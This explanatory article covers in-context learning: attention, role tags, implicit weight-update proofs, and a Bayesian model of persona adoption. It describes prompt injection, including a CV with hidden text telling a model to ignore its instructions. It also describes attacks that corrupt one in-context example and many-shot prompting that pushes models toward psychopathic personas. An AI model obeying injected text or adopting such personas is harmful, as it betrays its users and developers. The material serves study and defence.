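# In-context learning and how text in the context window changes a language model's behaviour

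## What a context window holds and what it would mean to reprogram a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses in that computation, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The same model can still translate, write code or play a character, depending on the text that comes before its answer. That text is its context, and the context window is all the text the model can use when it produces its next word, whoever wrote it. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the context, with no change to the weights.

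*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning", as if the examples in a prompt retrained the model for as long as they stayed there. A related but broader claim is that any text in the context can reprogram a model, whether it is an example, a web page or the model's own earlier output. Whether that is true depends largely on what "reprogram" means and how text acts on the network.

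### Tokens, weights and attention

Models handle text as tokens, which OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), define as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Given a sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, so the model's own output becomes part of its input.

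Training sets the weights. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss) and adjusts the weights to make each next token in the text more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further by training on narrower material, such as sample conversations.

Inside the network every token becomes a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves from one position in the text to another. For each position i the network computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j up to and including i a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The match between query and key decides how much position j counts:

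aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), and the output at position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sums run over the positions up to i. In words, each position takes a weighted average of what stands at earlier positions and at its own, and the text itself determines the weighting. (These attention weights are temporary quantities. They are different from the stored weights of the model.)

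The second part is a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. MLPs hold about 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion weights in the larger gpt-oss model, while attention holds less than one billion. So context reaches most of the model only through the vector that attention produces. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write A(x) for the output of attention for a token x alone, and A(C, x) for its output for the same token after a context C. The MLP that follows has the same weights in both cases but receives a different input. In gpt-oss, context also affects which weights are used. Each MLP block contains many sub-networks (128 in the larger model, 32 in the smaller), and a router selects four of them for each token based on a vector that already carries information from the earlier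 text.

The architecture allows a passage in the context window to contribute almost nothing. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the general design as one in which every token can attend to every other, which gives n² pairs for n tokens. In a model that writes from left to right, however, tokens cannot attend to later ones. In gpt-oss, alternate layers also reach only 128 tokens, and each attention unit has a learned extra term in the denominator of the formula above, which lets it attend to nothing at all.

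### What fills the window

In 2020, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model. The page equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so one million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

People type very little of that. A present-day agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It requests a search or runs a program, reads the result and decides on the next step, so its context contains text from many sources.

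| Text in the context | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions about the product and the task | The model's maker or the developer of the application |
| Descriptions of the available tools | The developer or the maker of the tool |
| User messages | The person using the product |
| Retrieved documents and project files | Potentially anyone |
| Tool results, such as a web page or the output of a program | A program, which may pass on text from anyone |
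| Memories and notes from earlier sessions | Often the model itself |
| The model's earlier answers, reasoning and requests to tools | Usually the model itself |

The "assistant" messages in a context window are usually the model's own earlier replies, but according to OpenAI's Model Spec, developers who use its models through the programming interface may also send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The model then continues from a conversation history that someone else wrote.

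Software also edits the text in the window. When a conversation nears the limit, the software behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the model summarise it, then starts a new window with the summary and the five most recently opened files. Developers who run gpt-oss are supposed to remove the reasoning from earlier turns. The various contributors to the window do not coordinate, so their instructions can conflict. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar describes requests in which the system prompt, the project files and the user gave conflicting instructions about whether to write code comments. The model has to resolve such conflicts each time using only the text in the window.

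### Role tags and prompt injection

The software around the model labels each stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text, so that the model can distinguish text from different sources. These labels are called role tags. A script called the chat template turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens that includes the tags, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

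Early chat models marked each speaker with plain words, putting "human:" before the user's text and "assistant:" before the reply. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), a model may confuse these markers with the same common words elsewhere. Developers moved to special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that do not occur in pretraining text. The gpt-oss format uses both. Special tokens mark where a message starts, where its body begins and where it ends, and an ordinary keyword such as "user" between the first two names the author. When the model calls a tool, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result as a message with the tool role, as *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes.

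OpenAI's Model Spec gives system messages more authority than developer messages, and developer messages more than user messages. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. The spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match it.

The model's architecture does not enforce the ranking. A role tag is one or more tokens in the same stream as everything else. Each has a vector and a key, like any other token, and influences the output through the same weighted averages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as "a single continuous stream of tokens". If the model treats tool text only as information, not as instructions, it does so because of its training.

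Prompt injection exploits this. The term, from 2022, refers to text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. He compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the input through a separate channel that the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no such channel. For them, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and he doubts that anyone will fully prevent prompt injection.

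### Learning from examples

Prompt injection is possible because text in the context window can change what a model does, which is also why these models are useful. Suppose someone gives a model the following text and lets it fill in the last label.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The soup arrived cold and the waiter vanished. | positive |
| Best meal I have had all year. | negative |
| We waited an hour for burnt toast. | positive |
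| Friendly staff, and the bread was still warm. | |

A model that goes by the ordinary meaning of the words will write "positive". One that goes by the examples will write "negative". Nobody has told it that the labels are the wrong way round, and its weights are the same as before, but it may well swap the next label too. (How reliably models do so is a matter for experiments with flipped labels.)

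Each labelled review is a demonstration, or shot, which pairs an input with a response. The terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Earlier work had tried in-context learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with modest results, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In the paper, zero-shot use gives the model an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot use gives it one demonstration, and few-shot use gives it as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, by comparison, typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task.

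In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model that swaps the fourth label has learned a new rule from the context or recognised a pattern from training. Its training data may have included many inverted labels and similar games. They meant their terms to cover both possibilities. The difference matters when we describe a model as reprogrammed, because recognition can only select from what the model learned in training.

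The effects of in-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how long they last. Fine-tuning on swapped reviews would change the model's behaviour in every later conversation. The table stops affecting the model when it leaves the window, unless the agent has saved a note about it and reads that note back in later.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Text in the context can reprogram the model" can mean at least three things. P(y | c, x) is the probability that a model with fixed weights outputs y when given context c followed by question x.

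The weak claim is that any text can alter the output probabilities. Formally, for any text c, P(y | c, x) differs from P(y | x) for at least some questions x and outputs y. If the reviews raise the chance of "negative" on the fourth line from 2 to 3 per cent, that is enough. Even this claim may not be trivial, because a network whose attention units can attend to nothing might in principle leave some text without effect. But a change in the sixth decimal place would satisfy the claim and would hardly count as reprogramming.

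The middle claim is that examples and personas shift a model's behaviour much as fine-tuning on them would. (A persona is a consistent character or set of traits that a model's answers express.) Let D be a set of examples and P′ the probabilities of the same model after fine-tuning on D. The claim is then that P(y | D, x) is close to P′(y | x), and its significance depends largely on the range of inputs x for which this holds. Agreement on further restaurant reviews would be unremarkable. It would be much more interesting if the model with D in its context and the fine-tuned model also began, to a similar degree, to mislabel film reviews or give contrary answers to questions unrelated to reviews.

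The strong claim is that any text, not just examples and personas, can install a new policy, meaning a new rule for how the model responds across many situations, whatever the text's source or label. On this view, a tool could fetch a web page for some other purpose, the page could contain reviews with swapped labels, and the model would start swapping labels in the user's own work even if the page were tagged as data.

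The word "any" is ambiguous here. Read literally, the claim covers every text, so a single bread recipe that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged refutes it. A more charitable reading is that for every source and every label, some wording would reprogram the model. That is much harder to refute, because one wording's failure doesn't rule out that another would have worked. It is also the reading that worries people in security, whose opponents have time to search for such a wording.

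### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs are exact, but their generality limits what they show about a particular model. Dherin and colleagues prove that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to its MLP weights. This is called an implicit weight update because no weight actually changes. The result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training, so it applies equally to a model that learns from the reviews and one that produces noise. Measurements are needed to find out how large and useful the effect is.

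To build a fitted theory, researchers start with measured behaviour, such as the rise in the probability of "negative" as swapped reviews accumulate, and look for an equation that reproduces it. If the equation also predicts cases not used in the fitting, that is real evidence for the middle claim, although quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

Controlled experiments give the most direct evidence on the middle and strong claims. An experimenter can put the same examples into the context of one copy of a model and the training data of another, then ask both the same questions. An experimenter can also move a passage from the user's message to a tool result, changing nothing else. The findings hold for the models and tasks tested, and models change every few months. The same output can also have different causes. If a model follows a sentence equally under a user tag and a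 tool tag, it may have misidentified the source or, as Ye and colleagues point out, identified it correctly but failed to apply the ranking.

Researchers can help separate those two cases by testing whether the model's internal activations (the vectors at each position) represent the text as coming from a tool or from the user. To establish that the model also acts on this information, they have to alter the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

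Simulated agents and reports from deployed systems come closer to the situations people care about, with long tasks and contexts full of mixed material, but it is harder to isolate causes in them. When an agent abandons its goal after several hundred steps, the cause may be a document, its own earlier mistakes, the length of the context or some combination of these. Researchers can rerun a simulation with one element removed, but they can seldom do this with a reported incident. Reports from deployed systems also reach the public because something went wrong, so they show that a failure can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

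The strong claim would fail for tool results if training could make a model ignore any instructions in them, whatever their wording. A good score on a test of known attacks does not show this. A model that refuses to send a file of passwords to a stranger may have recognised the request as tool text, and should then also withstand new kinds of attack. Or it may have recognised a kind of attack it saw in training. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorization, and only a test using attacks unlike those in training can distinguish them.

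## Proofs that context acts like a change of weights

In November and December 2022, three groups of researchers published versions of the idea that a transformer (the stack of attention layers and MLPs described above) may in effect train a small model on the examples in its context while computing its answer. Their proofs cover simplified networks and contexts made of examples. Dherin and colleagues' later theorem covers almost any transformer and any text, but it shows less about learning.

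### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Gradient descent is the usual way of training a network. It works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take the smallest possible model, y = wx, which has a single weight w, and two examples (x, y): (1, 2) and (2, 4). Both fit the rule y = 2x, so training should move w towards 2. If the error is ½Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)², one step with learning rate η (the size of the step) gives

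w₁ = w₀ − η Σ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the sum is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10, so the new weight is 1. This is halfway to the correct weight of 2, so for a new input of 3 the model now predicts 3 instead of 6.

An attention layer can produce the same 3 without any change to its weights. The proof requires linear attention, which omits the softmax (the exponential and the division in the attention formula), so the output is Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ. If each example's key is its x, its value is 0.1 times its y, and the query is the new input, 3, then the layer outputs (3·1)·0.2 + (3·2)·0.4 = 3. The two calculations agree for every input because, from a starting weight of zero, both equal η Σ yᵢxᵢx, with the multiplications done in a different order.

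Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. One can choose the weights of a single linear attention layer so that it performs one gradient step on examples whose inputs and outputs are vectors, and a stack of K such layers performs K steps. (They average the error over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the learning rate.) Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that a single linear attention layer achieves the lowest possible training error on random linear regression problems by performing one gradient step.

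In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues kept the softmax and the MLPs. They proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step on a problem with d-dimensional inputs if the length of its internal vectors grows in proportion to d. If the length grows with d², the transformer can carry out an update of ridge regression, which solves directly for the best-fitting weights while penalising large ones.

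Dai and colleagues, who coined the phrase "implicit finetuning", started from the attention of ordinary language models. They drop the softmax and split the output of an attention unit into two parts, one from the question alone and one from the demonstrations. The demonstration part equals ΔW·q, where ΔW = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ, a sum of value vectors multiplied by key vectors. Gradient descent changes a layer's weights by a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the value vectors and inputs in place of the key vectors. But the algebra doesn't make the value vectors errors. In the regression construction, someone chose the weights so that the values would encode the right answers, whereas in a language model they encode whatever training on text produced.

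### What trained networks turn out to do

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether it does by training single linear attention layers on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples and its own hidden rule. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. The layer also behaved like a gradient step on inputs larger than any in its training, where its error grew as gradient descent's did.

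Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. Each token in these experiments had held both x and y, which does not happen in ordinary text. When the researchers put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer network seemed to use its first layer to copy each pair into one token and its second to take the gradient step. It learned to do this only with softmax in the first layer. The researchers limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression, and expect gradient descent to be one of several mechanisms behind in-context learning.

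Gradient descent describes larger networks less well. The main model of Akyürek and colleagues had 16 layers and worked on eight-dimensional problems without noise. Its predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the weights with the smallest squared error, and much further from those of a single gradient step. The best-fitting textbook method also changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data. "Gradient descent" is therefore too narrow a name for what transformers learn to do, even on linear regression.

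Most of these proofs also leave out softmax, which real models have. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, put it back for tasks in which the answer is a class instead of a number. If all inputs have length one, they show, softmax attention can carry out a gradient step in which each example counts according to its similarity to the question:

score for class c = constant × Σᵢ [yᵢ = c] exp(xᵢ·x/σ²) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ·x/σ²)

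where the bracket is 1 for examples of class c and 0 for others, and σ sets how quickly the influence of an example falls off with distance. Mathematicians call such a similarity measure a kernel. The denominator acts as a learning rate that depends on the context, since it makes each example count for less when many of them lie close to the question.

They then trained one-layer models on contexts of 100 labelled points in five classes. Most learned roughly this method. Some learned the reverse, attending to the examples furthest from the question and ruling out their labels. So the link with gradient descent still holds with softmax, at least in one layer on an artificial task. The layer's method can also be described without gradients, as a vote among the examples in which the nearest ones count most.

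### One example can dominate

Adding a third example, (10, −100), to the first two makes the products of x and y 2, 8 and −1,000. They sum to −990, so one gradient step from zero takes the weight to −99, and the prediction for an input of 3 is −297. Each example contributes the product of its input and label to the step, so the new example has a hundred times the effect of the other two together. Averaging the error instead of summing it would still leave the weight at −33, and ordinary least squares gives about −9.4, which still has the wrong sign.

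The example can look less strange. For the model to answer 30 for an input of 3, its weight must be 10, and the example (10, 9) produces exactly that weight.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that trained networks can have this weakness. In a one-layer linear transformer trained on regression, an attacker can force any output by replacing any one example. The attacker can draw the false input at random and solve for the label, or pick any nonzero label and solve for the input. Either way, the attacker must know the trained weights, the other examples and the question.

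Anwar and colleagues also attacked ordinary eight-layer transformers, built like GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) but trained only on regression, with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples in each context. They had no formula for damaging changes to these models, so they used the model's gradients to search for them. Altering the input of a single example was usually enough to bring the output close to the target. An attacker who could alter only labels generally had to change several. Models with more layers were not consistently harder to attack. Longer contexts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share.

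Adversarial training, in which researchers attack the network as it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway, did help. Networks trained against three altered examples also became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven. Training a network for 500,000 ordinary steps and then 100,000 adversarial ones worked about as well as 500,000 adversarial steps from the start. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean contexts, moderately when the training was against altered labels and very slightly when it was against altered inputs.

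This matters for the strong claim, because the architecture was the same before and after. The ease with which one example took over came from the method that the network had learned, and further training changed that method without stopping the network from learning from examples. Anwar and colleagues caution that regression is a simple task. Moreover, every token in their contexts was part of an example from which the network was supposed to learn, so the experiment does not touch on the harder case of text that a model should read without obeying. (Proofs about separating instructions from data address that case.)

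The same attacks also test what a network computes. If a GPT-2-style transformer performed one gradient step, an attack derived from the formula for that step should drive its output to the chosen target. The attacks raised these networks' error, but the outputs missed the target. Attacks also transferred poorly between these networks and ordinary least squares. They often failed to transfer even between two large networks with the same architecture and training procedure, which differed only in the random numbers used at the start. Anwar and colleagues, von Oswald among them, conclude that standard transformers probably do something different from either textbook method, although failed attacks can't show what they do instead.

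### Rewriting any context as a change of weights

All these constructions depend on particular weights and on contexts made up of examples. The theorem that Dherin and colleagues published in 2025, and have since revised, requires neither. It concerns only the point where attention's output enters the MLP.

Let a be the attention output for the current token when some chunk of the context is missing, and let a + δ be the output when the chunk is present. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. With the chunk in place, that gives W(a + δ). Now delete the chunk, and look for a matrix M that makes up for the loss when one adds it to W:

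(W + M)a = W(a + δ), which requires Ma = Wδ

Many matrices meet this condition. The smallest of them, by the sum of its squared entries, is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying the formula by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = |a|². This M is the smallest because the condition fixes the dot product of each row of M with a, and the shortest vector with a given dot product with a points along a. The formula fails only when a = 0, because it would divide by zero. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as it would with the chunk present, so it produces the same output.

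A case with two dimensions shows the formula at work. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, with a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 0.5). With the chunk present, W(a + δ) = (1, 0.5). Without it, the formula gives

M = (0, 0.5)ᵀ(1, 0) / 1 = [0 0; 0.5 0], so W + M = [1 0; 0.5 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying W + M by (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), the same as before.

The matrix M has rank one, which means it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It responds only to the part of its input that lies along a, and it changes the output only in the direction of Wδ. An input at right angles to a, such as (0, 1), therefore gives the same output with W + M as with W. Dherin and colleagues point out that researchers who edit facts in language models by hand also use rank-one changes to MLP weights.

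M responds only to the direction of a, so the update depends on the query token, the token the network is processing. Suppose that for the next token, a is (0, 1) and the same chunk adds (0.5, 0). The correct result is (0.5, 1), but the first token's matrix gives (0, 1), as though the chunk were absent. The second token therefore needs its own matrix, as does every later token. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights for all later text.

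### Real transformer blocks

In practice, each block has a skip connection, which carries the output of attention around the MLP and adds it to the MLP's output. Changing W corrects what goes through the MLP, but the skip connection still carries a instead of a + δ. The full theorem therefore also adds δ to the block's final bias, a fixed vector added to the block's output. In the example above, δ is (0, 0.5). Activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour without a prompt, also adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Dherin and colleagues regard steering vectors and rank-one edits as two aspects of what a context already does.

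The first version of the theorem covered only the last token and the first block, and it simplified the skip connection. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended it to every position and every block of a standard transformer, including the skip connections and the normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The formula has the same form as before. If f is the MLP's full input without the context and g is its full input with the context, the weight change is W(g − f)fᵀ/|f|², which still has rank one, and the bias changes too. Innocenti and Achour checked the result on a five-layer transformer that solves linear regression.

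Many recent models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found substitutes elsewhere in the block, such as a vector that rescales the MLP's output. Their proof covers the designs of open-weight model families such as Llama and Mixtral. They also tested the identity on Google's pretrained Gemma 3, where a version with recomputed weights and no prompt produced the same tokens as the original with its prompt. At the lower numerical precision common in practice, rounding errors reduced the agreement to 87.5 per cent, but a more stable form of the calculation raised it to 98 per cent. The weights had to be recomputed for every token, and Goldwaser and colleagues present the result as a way to describe models, not to run them more efficiently.

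### How far the rewritten change resembles training

Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of context as a learning process. If the context grows by one token at a time, each token slightly changes the implicit weight update, and each change can be written as a step of gradient descent. Any sequence of changes can be written this way if a new error function can be chosen at each step. For example, moving a number w from 5 to 7 to 4 is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the function −2w and then on 3w. In their revised paper, Dherin and colleagues call the gradient form "an algebraic consequence" of adding up changes. They argue that the important part is the content of each gradient, which measures how much the new token changes the output of attention.

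With linear attention, examples as context and weights like those that von Oswald and colleagues chose, the gradients become those of the ordinary squared error, and the whole context has the same effect as one gradient step on the examples. The older constructions are therefore special cases in which the implicit update is also a useful learning step. The theorem also holds for untrained networks, where the update is not useful for learning.

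The reasoning behind the formula hardly depends on attention either, and it would also work for an image classifier. If a is a photograph of a dog and a + δ is a photograph of a cat, some rank-one change to the first layer makes the classifier respond to the dog as it used to respond to the cat. Few people would say that the cat photograph had retrained the classifier. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they attribute in-context learning less to the details of attention than to ordinary networks' ability to turn a change of input into a change of weights.

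They therefore ran experiments to see whether the updates resemble learning. The first, on a ten-layer transformer, only checked the algebra, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. A second compared context with real fine-tuning, using a one-layer transformer that could already solve regression problems from context, with two-dimensional inputs and up to 100 examples. They computed the implicit weight update from the first i examples, then fine-tuned the same network's MLP matrix on those examples, one at a time. As i grew, the error fell in much the same way under both methods, and the two changes to the matrix pointed in very similar directions.

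That directly supports the middle claim, but in a very small network trained for exactly this kind of problem. The evidence from language models is more mixed. Dai and colleagues compared demonstrations with fine-tuning on the same examples in models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. The demonstrations fixed 86 and 89 per cent of the answers that fine-tuning had fixed. However, the two methods changed the output of attention in rather different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.186 and 0.225 (1 would mean the same direction, and random changes scored about 0).

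A further experiment by Dherin and colleagues shows that context can be exactly equivalent to a weight update even in a network that learns poorly from it. They replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. The theorem also applies to this network. With attention, the implicit weight updates from successive examples shrank towards zero, as one would expect of a method that is settling on an answer. With the recurrent network they stayed erratic, which Dherin and colleagues offer as the reason such networks learn poorly from context.

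The update also lasts only as long as the context is present. To make a lasting update, Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed matrix to the updates for up to 100 different questions after the same context. In a one-layer network for regression, that matrix nearly reproduced the context's effect on new questions. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to deeper models. Such a matrix is an approximation, and someone has to calculate it and install it in the model.

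The theorem does not even show that every text changes the output. If a token leaves the output of attention unchanged, δ is zero and so is M. In the short-range layers of gpt-oss, for example, distant tokens contribute nothing directly, though they may still act through other layers. When δ is not zero, the smallest update has size |Wδ|/|a|, which is 0.5 in the two-dimensional example and can be calculated for any passage in an open-weight model. This size does not determine whether the passage changes the model's answer, because later layers can amplify or cancel the difference.

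## The Bayesian account: examples as evidence for a persona

A second line of theory, the Bayesian account, treats the context as evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, or what kind of character is speaking. It predicts numbers such as how many swapped reviews it takes before a model writes "negative". Dherin and colleagues' theorem gives the size of the change that a passage makes inside a transformer block, but doesn't predict these numbers.

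### Concepts learned in pretraining

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short encyclopedia biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict its words well, a model has to infer early on that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this kind of hidden pattern a latent concept. In their account, pretraining teaches a model many such concepts and how to infer which one a text follows.

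Examples in a prompt make use of the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". A real biography would hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but the biography concept still accounts for the list better than most others do. Written as a formula, the prediction is an average over concepts:

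P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on one concept, and the model behaves as if it had selected that concept.

Xie and colleagues proved that this works for text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each. With enough examples, an ideal predictor reaches the lowest possible error if the training data includes the right concept and each example adds more information about that concept than the unnatural joins between examples remove. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

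To test the idea, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when it contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a new rule from its context or recognises one it learned in training, and these small networks could only recognise rules from training.

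### Prior, likelihood and log odds

In the restaurant review example, the two hypotheses are that the labels are normal and that they are swapped. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before any examples, say 2 per cent for swapped labels. The likelihood is the probability of the observed text if that hypothesis is true. Suppose each review with a swapped label is ten times as likely if the labels are swapped as if they are normal.

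Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 2 per cent means odds of 1 to 49. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, so they become 10 to 49 after one example, 100 to 49 after two and 1,000 to 49 after three. These odds are equivalent to probabilities of 17, 67 and 95 per cent.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds (in natural logarithms) start at −3.9, and each example adds 2.3. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50 per cent, and in general

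probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

This S-shaped curve is the sigmoid. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. In its pure form, then, the Bayesian account lets context select among hypotheses the model already represents, but not add new ones.

### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied this to personas. They consider two hypotheses, that the answers come from a given persona and that they do not, and propose

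log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds of the persona with no examples and no steering, so it serves as the prior. N is the number of examples, all in character, and γ is the strength of the evidence they provide. The exponent contains a discount α between 0 and 1. If α were 0, every example would count equally, as in the reviews. Bigelow and colleagues include the discount because earlier many-shot experiments had found diminishing returns that followed a power law.

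The remaining term describes activation steering. The researchers record a model's activations at one layer for answers that fit the persona and for answers that do not, and subtract one average from the other. They then add m times the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs, and a converts m into log odds. Because the vector is the same whatever the prompt contains, they expect it to shift the log odds by a constant. They therefore interpret steering as a change of prior and examples as a change in the evidence. (The formula alone can't distinguish a new prior from a fixed amount of extra evidence, since both add a constant.)

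The table uses invented values (b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5), so the evidence equals the square root of N. In the last column, steering against the persona subtracts 1 from the log odds.

| Examples (N) | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 5% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
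| 64 | 4 | 98% | 95% |

The crossing point N* is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, this takes 4², or 16, examples. With steering, it takes 5², or 25. Subtracting another 1 would raise the number to 36, so each further unit of steering takes more examples to offset than the last. But by 64 examples, the steering makes little difference.

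### Testing the formula

The main tests used three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Bigelow and colleagues chose five personas that such models rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer. The examples were earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character.

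The researchers measured the probability of an in-character answer at 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and at 29 steering strengths. Each measurement was an average over 100 random selections of examples. They fitted a, b, γ and α to these averages, leaving out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, and then used the fitted values to predict the results for those strengths.

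For Llama, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the crossing points had a correlation of 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both were 0.97 for Gemma.

The formula also worked on a task without a persona, in which Llama labelled financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples with the three labels swapped. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples before it adopted the swapped labels. For traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

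These predictions covered new steering strengths, but the model, persona and context lengths were the same as in the fit. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could predict a new persona's crossing point without first measuring some of its curve. Correlation is also a lenient measure for curves that mostly climb from near 0 to near 100 per cent.

### Why behaviour can look stable and then change

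The sigmoid is flatter near its two ends, so the same evidence changes the probability less there. One more unit of evidence raises the probability from 2 to 5 per cent at log odds of −4, but from 50 to 73 per cent at log odds of zero. Evidence that accumulates steadily can therefore leave behaviour almost unchanged for a long time and then change it sharply.

Suppose that b is −8 and the other values stay the same. The persona's probability is 0.03 per cent with no examples, still below 5 per cent after 25, 50 per cent after 64 and 95 per cent after 121. Someone who stopped testing at 25 examples would conclude that the examples hardly mattered, although the log odds would already have risen by five of the eight units needed to reach 50 per cent.

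The change is even sharper if the software always picks the likelier answer instead of drawing one at random. In the table, the probability is 47 per cent at 15 examples and 53 per cent at 17, so the answer would flip between them. Near the crossing point, a small amount of steering can also flip the answer. Bigelow and colleagues consider such sudden shifts a safety problem and suggest that developers could use the formula to anticipate them.

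### Whether safety training removes a behaviour

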